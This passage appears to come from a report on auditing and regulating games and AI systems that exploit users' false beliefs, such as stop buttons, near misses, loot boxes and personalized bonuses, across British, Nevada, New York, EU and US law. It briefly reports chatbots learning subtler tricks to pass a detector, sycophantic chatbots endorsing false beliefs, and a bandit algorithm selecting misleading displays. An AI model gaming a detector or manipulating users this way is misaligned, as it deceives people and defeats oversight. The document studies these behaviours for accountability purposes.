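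Of these methods, this one comes closest to detecting the exploitation of false beliefs, because a sycophantic chatbot may be endorsing a user's false belief. But the auditor has to learn from examples of genuinely good replies. Beigi and colleagues got theirs by checking replies that people had preferred against known correct answers. The same check is possible for beliefs about roulette, where the odds are known. It is much harder for a user's theory about why their videos get few views, because nobody outside the company that runs the platform knows the right answer.

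Rewarding a system for passing a detector can also teach it subtler tricks, as happened with the filter in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues. An auditor should therefore keep some tests out of training.

### False alarms and privacy

Even a good test will produce many false alarms if exploitation is rare. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 games, of which 20 exploit a false belief, with a test that catches 80% of exploitative games and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 16 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980. Only about a quarter of the flagged games would actually exploit a false belief, so the regulator should run an experiment with real players before imposing a penalty.

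If one in five games exploited players' false beliefs, about 80% of the games flagged by the same test would be doing so. Nobody knows the real share, and it can't be estimated from published cases because researchers tend to examine products they already suspect.

Privacy is a problem because an auditor looking for users with false beliefs has to collect much the same information as a company that wants to exploit them. A list of players whose choices mark them as susceptible would be valuable to a marketing department, and it might also reveal something about the players' health. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, fitted neural networks to the choices of 34 people with depression, 33 with bipolar disorder and 34 healthy people in a two-option task to study how such disorders affect decisions. If illness does change how people choose, an auditor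 could also mistake its effects for signs of manipulation.

Auditors can reduce these risks by working with a random sample of users, deleting the individual networks after calculating group averages, and giving the company only the averages. Tests with paired simulated players avoid almost all of these risks because they require no personal data beyond what was used to train the policy. Questions about belief require real people, but these can be paid volunteers if they resemble the customers the policy learned from. People with gambling problems may be the hardest to recruit responsibly, because the experiment would expose them to the displays that might harm them.

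## Laws and rules

An auditor who has shown that a game exploits a false belief still needs a law that prohibits it, and very few laws mention players' beliefs. Gambling regulators mostly ban particular features, such as stop buttons, which an inspector can check for without questioning players. Consumer law covers any practice that misleads people, including new ones, but enforcing it takes more evidence.

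### Stop buttons and false wins in Britain

In 2021 the Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling in Great Britain, announced a ban on online slot features that "speed up play or give the illusion of control over the outcome", in a statement that the trade site SoloAzar reprinted. It also banned sounds and images that "give the illusion of a win" when players get back no more than their stake. In January 2025 it extended such rules to other online casino games. Its *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* mentions the illusion of control in connection with "turbo" features and "slam stops", the British name for stop buttons.

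The binding text is the Gambling Commission's *RTS 14*, part of the technical standards for online gambling:

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Stop buttons, "turbo" and "quick spin" | Casino games must not let customers shorten the wait for a result |
| Speed of slots | At least 2.5 seconds from the start of one game to the start of the next |
| Speed of other casino games, except poker between players | At least 5 seconds |
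| Losses disguised as wins | No celebration of a return at or below the stake |
| Several casino games at once | No function that makes this easier |

None of these rules depends on what players believe. A regulator doesn't have to show that anyone thinks a stop button has an effect, and a company can't defend the button by showing that its customers know it has none.

The minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin allows 24 spins a minute. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, even the three heaviest users of the stop button played 16.6 spins a minute. On a machine like the one in that experiment, the speed limit alone would probably have changed little, and the ban on stop buttons would have mattered more.

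The rule on celebrations would cut the share of spins with winning sounds from 41% to 14% on the simulator that Dixon and colleagues used. The rule still allows operators to show the amount returned, highlight the winning lines briefly and play a short sound to mark the result. Some players may mistake that sound for a small win.

The ban on stop buttons has an exception for games in which customers lose their stake unless they act. The exception seems to cover "crash" games, where a multiplier climbs until it stops at a random point and the player has to cash out before then. Players control when they cash out, but they may think they can sense when the crash is coming.

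Two broader rules could cover features not on the list. Under RTS 14, products must not actively encourage customers to chase losses, raise their stakes or continue after indicating that they want to stop. The guidance applies this to any feature that "could reasonably be expected" to make such behaviour more likely, so the company's intention doesn't matter. RTS 7, which covers random outcomes, forbids designs that may reasonably be expected to mislead customers about the likelihood of a result. One of its examples is replacing ordinary losses with near misses, as Universal's machines did in the 1980s.

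### What changed after the British rules

The Gambling Commission has evaluated the 2021 rules for slots. The law firm Wiggin reports that the share of sessions lasting more than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. According to Focus Gaming News' *UK Gambling Commission says slot reforms helped reduce play intensity*, the Commission saw no increase in staking in response to the slower spins, and the share of stakes at the highest values fell. It also found no evidence that players enjoyed the games less. The Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* reports that reported binge gambling stayed stable.

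The share of long sessions fell by about 12%, which suggests that some people played fewer spins. A slower game makes the same number of spins take longer, so long sessions should have become more common if players had kept to their usual number.

It is much harder to say which rule caused this. The Gambling Commission changed several features at once for every operator, so no players remained under the old rules for comparison. The period also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. The Commission points out that many customers had never used slam stops, so the ban could not have affected them directly. Session lengths and stakes also don't measure whether fewer people thought they could influence the reels. A regulator could find out more next time by introducing each ban for a random half of customers first and asking both halves what they believe.

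The Gambling Commission planned to publish a report on the wider gambling reforms by the end of 2026, with research by the organisation NatCen.

### Near misses in Nevada

Nevada used to set a numerical limit on near misses. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technology Division Technical Policies* (2012) allowed the losing symbols next to a top-award symbol to have at most 12 times its weight on the reel. This limit was generous enough that Harrigan's clustered reel, described earlier, would have passed with its ratio of 10 to 1. At the maximum ratio, a jackpot symbol with one of the 72 numbers on a virtual reel would land on the payline in 1.4% of spins and just above or below it in 16.7%.

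Even that limit no longer applies. In March 2026, the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026) withdrew nearly all of the 2012 policies as part of an effort to streamline regulation. The Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require that any symbol shown on a reel can also come up in the result, unless the game's rules specify otherwise. They don't limit how rarely the symbol comes up or how often it stops just off the line. A drafting note in the Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) identifies the old near-miss policy as the origin of this section, but the proposed amendments leave out the policy's ratio.

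The notice gives no reason for dropping the ratio. The evidence that near misses prolong play is weak, so one could argue that little was lost. But in an experiment, Palmer and colleagues found that near misses lead people to bet more and start the next spin sooner, and a casino profits from both.

Other parts of the new standards deal with false beliefs quite directly. A machine may not use words such as "Due" or "Overdue" to suggest that a result is more likely than it is, which would encourage the gambler's fallacy. Another rule covers bonus rounds in which the player picks, say, one of five chests. If the prize is already set, so that every chest would give the same one, the machine may not afterwards show different prizes in the other four. Otherwise players could conclude that a different choice would have won more, and that they might choose better next time. This comes close to a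 ban on creating an illusion of control, though the standards don't use the term.

Nevada has also dropped its requirement for a prominent notice whenever a game's probabilities change between rounds. The Nevada Gaming Control Board (2025) proposed deleting the requirement, and it no longer appears in the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026). Under the new standards, the rules of play must explain what can change and when. A player who doesn't read them could keep judging the machine by odds that no longer apply.

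### Loot boxes

Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes were games of chance, which companies may not offer without a licence. Brazil's narrower ban, part of a 2025 law on protecting children online, took effect in March 2026 and covers loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. Australia relies on age ratings. Since September 2024, newly classified games with paid loot boxes have needed at least an M rating, which advises against play by children under 15 but doesn't stop shops from selling them the game. Games that simulate gambling get an R18+ rating, which bars shops from selling them to minors.

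A ban does little if nobody enforces it. In 2022 the legal researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium, which had banned the sale of items with random contents, and found that 82 still sold them.

Elsewhere, publishers may sell loot boxes but must disclose the odds. Xiao and colleagues found that about 96% of top iPhone games with loot boxes in China disclosed them, as the law required. In the United Kingdom, where disclosure depended on the industry's own rules, 64% did.

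In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, announced a $20 million settlement with the company behind *Genshin Impact*. The FTC alleged that the company had misled players, including children, about the odds of winning rare prizes in its loot boxes. It also alleged that the company had misled them about what the prizes cost by making them convert their money through several virtual currencies. Under the settlement, the company must publish odds and exchange rates, let players buy loot boxes with ordinary money, and get a parent's consent before selling them to anyone under 16. The company disputed many of the allegations.

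Such disclosure may do only part of what regulators hope. In the loot box experiments described earlier, buyers who saw the full odds still overestimated their chance of a jackpot, though much less than others did. Better information hardly changed how much people would pay.

Disclosure rules also leave most of the display unregulated. A publisher could still show many rare items on the spinning reel, and a learning system could adjust their share of the reel every day, without making the published odds wrong.

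### Limits on personalization

In the personalized version of the invented game, the misleading display lost money when everyone saw it and made money only when the system could pick out susceptible players. A limit on personalization would make such a trick unprofitable even if no one discovered it.

On 9 October 2026, New York's gambling regulator formally proposed a limit of this kind, which would bar companies from using AI to customize bonuses or wagers (Pearson 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). A draft from the spring covered personalized promotions, suggested bets and suggested amounts, and according to Gaming Intelligence it would have applied to every kind of gambling licence. The October version also goes beyond sports betting (iGaming Times 2026, *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*). The proposal followed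 a request from Governor Kathy Hochul, who also asked for biometric checks at login (Legal Sports Report, *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets*).

A second proposed rule would require sportsbooks to identify at-risk customers and check in with them. It uses thresholds from New Jersey, one of which concerns deposits of more than $10,000.

The regulator's chair, Brian O'Dwyer, told Pearson that the industry was "on notice" and might not like the solution if it failed to act. A leading advocate of reform dismissed the rules as "the appearance of reform". DraftKings said it already followed New Jersey's thresholds. If so, the criticism of that rule seems fair, at least for one of the largest companies. The AI rule could change more, because it would prohibit the kind of work done by the model that reportedly steered DraftKings' bonuses towards likely losers.

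The final rule's effect depends largely on how it defines AI. A company could use a spreadsheet formula to rank customers by how much they lost last month and send the biggest bonuses to those who lost the most. The formula might not count as AI, but it would pick out many of the same people as an AI system would.

Other bills go further. New York's A08916, in committee since January 2026, would also stop sportsbooks from using AI to track customers' betting habits, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08916* (2025). The federal SAFE Bet Act, introduced in 2024, would ban both this tracking and AI-driven betting products, according to *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If companies also use AI to spot customers who are getting into trouble, a ban on tracking could prevent that unless the bills made an exception.

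The Massachusetts regulator is still collecting information. In September 2026 it told its staff to question DraftKings and survey other licensees about their use of AI, according to iGaming Times' *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (2026). *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Maine's regulator is monitoring the matter but has no rule on AI, and that its draft code for online casinos would not add one. DraftKings denies wrongdoing, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026).

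Regulators surveying companies about AI would learn more by asking what number each system maximizes, which offers and displays it can choose from, and whether it learns from customers' responses. Asking only whether companies use AI would reveal little.

Nevada allows some personalization. Under *Regulation 14*, a machine may use an "identifier" to decide which games to present to a player. The identifier can be based on factors such as how often the player visits, how much they bet, or what they do on social media. The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires a log entry stating the basis each time a system assigns an identifier, but operators have to keep the entry for only 30 days. An auditor could use these logs to check whether heavy losers see different games, but might have to request them within that time.

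### General laws on manipulation

The European Union's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that are likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It can apply even if every stated fact is true, because it also covers misleading overall presentation. Authorities don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

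The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including claims that a product can make it easier to win games of chance. A company that advertised a lucky charm with such a claim would break the law even if nobody believed it. Reels that stop when the player taps involve no explicit claim, so a court would have to decide whether they are likely to deceive people.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

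According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, the word "purposefully" does not limit it to manipulation that a human intended. For example, a system can fall under the ban if it picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or if it learned them because they earned approval in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second example describes the chatbots in the experiments by Williams and colleagues quite well. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the article differently.

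Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. An illusion of control is not a vulnerability of this kind. A system that learned to target children or people in debt might fall under the ban, but one that targeted adults who tap quickly probably would not.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the site sold blue checkmarks that users could mistake for proof of identity. That mistake is about an account rather than about cause and effect, and people at the company introduced the feature deliberately.

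Part of the same fine concerned researchers' access to public data. Under Article 40, approved researchers can also request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks such as harm to users' health. They could ask a large video platform for the records needed to test whether its feed encourages false beliefs about refreshing. They can't use Article 40 to get logs from an ordinary online casino, because it doesn't publish its users' material and so isn't a platform under the Act.

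The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which it planned to propose in late 2026. The Commission's consultation on the act covered manipulative interfaces, addictive design, loot boxes and personalization that takes advantage of people's weaknesses. The act could close some of the gaps between existing laws, depending on how much of this the final text includes.

In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive practices without proving intent. It has to show that a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial harm which consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. Under FTC policy, a small loss to each of many people can count as substantial harm.

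Private lawsuits over addictive design have met a different obstacle, a federal law known as Section 230 that protects companies when they publish other people's material. In 2023 a federal judge in California let young users and their families pursue claims against social media companies over features such as weak parental controls, but she dismissed claims over the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement because of Section 230. That protection would be much less useful to a game company whose software chooses among displays the company made itself.

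In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The laws don't require proof that a feed misled anyone, but they don't protect adults.

### The bandit that found a misleading display

Suppose the company with the invented game offers it for money in an online casino. Its designers make two displays. A tap stops the reels in the first display and does nothing in the second. The designers only want to know which is more popular, and nobody expects players to think that the timing of a tap affects the result. The bandit settles on the first display because it earns 70 cents per player, compared with 50 for the second.

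| Rule | Does it reach this display? | What the regulator would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| British ban on stop buttons | Yes | That a tap shortens the wait |
| Duty to publish odds | Not if the odds are right | That the published odds are missing or false |
| New York's proposed AI rule | No, because it concerns bonuses and wagers | That AI customized one of these |
| EU consumer law | Probably | That the display is likely to deceive people and change what they do |
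| Article 5 of the AI Act | Possibly | The same, plus significant harm |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Probably | That the display is likely to mislead reasonable people about something important |

In Britain, an inspector could tap the screen a few times to confirm that tapping shortens the spin. The company would then have to remove the display from the bandit's options. Suppose the bandit instead chooses how long the last reel pauses beside a jackpot symbol. Tapping would not shorten the spin, so the ban on stop buttons would not apply. The regulator would have to rely on the broader rules about misleading designs and show what effect one could reasonably expect the pause to have. Lists of banned features work well for tricks that regulators already know, but a system with many options is likely to find others.

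The hesitating reel could be even harder to regulate on a machine in a Nevada casino. Manufacturers need approval before they modify a machine, but *Regulation 14* does not count changes to graphics, sound or animation as modifications unless players need them to understand the game or its outcome. The technical standards make a similar exception for the logs of software changes. A slower reel could qualify for both exceptions, so the bandit might slow the reel without approval or an entry in the required log. The result on the screen would still have to be accurate and not misleading, but a near miss correctly shows that the player has lost.

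Another Nevada rule might incidentally prohibit the bandit. Machines must not alter any function "based on the actual hold percentage", which is the share of bets that the machine has kept. A bandit that maximizes recorded revenue responds partly to that share, because recorded revenue rises when players are unlucky. The rule would not prohibit a bandit that maximizes the number of rounds, which doesn't respond to that share but could exploit the same belief just as well.

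EU consumer law would cover both the stop button and the hesitating reel, and the company's ignorance would be no defence. Because the bandit's records come from an experiment, the regulator could use them to show that the display raised play from 10 rounds to 14. To show that it did so by deceiving players, the regulator would also need to ask them about their beliefs, for example in a controlled test like those in the previous section.

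The number of people the display deceives also matters. If it convinces 40% of players, a court could well find that it is likely to deceive the average consumer, but that is harder to argue if it convinces only the susceptible tenth. The directive gives extra protection to identifiable groups who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or "credulity". Although the law doesn't require intent, this extra protection applies only if the company could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. A company whose bandit found those players by their fast tapping might say that it didn't know they were credulous.

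Under the AI Act, the company might first argue that a bandit with two running averages isn't an AI system. The Commission's guidelines on that definition exclude some simple systems, such as those that predict with an average. But they also include reinforcement learning among the techniques the Act covers, so it's unclear whether the argument would succeed. A neural network that did the same thing would clearly be an AI system.

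The larger obstacle is showing significant harm. In the invented game, a believer loses an average of $1.00 a session instead of $0.50. Even at one session a day, the extra loss is only about $180 a year. With stakes a hundred times higher, it would be about $18,000, which few people would call insignificant. Between those amounts, whether the harm is significant would depend largely on who the players are and what they can afford. The Act also mentions harm to groups, and a million players who each lose an extra 20 cents a session would lose $200,000 in total. It is unclear whether a court would add up small losses this way, but the FTC's policy expressly allows for it.

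No rule in the table requires the company to record which displays the bandit could have chosen, or how likely it was to choose each one. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but its list of those systems does not include ordinary games. If the company deletes its old data, a regulator may be able to show that the current display misleads players but not that an algorithm selected it. This makes little difference under a ban on deceptive displays, but it matters more for a fine under the AI Act, or for deciding whether to change the display or the reward that led to it.

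If a regulator or a customer points out to the company that players think the timing matters, and the company keeps the display because it earns 20 cents more, it can no longer say that the bandit exploited this belief without its knowledge.
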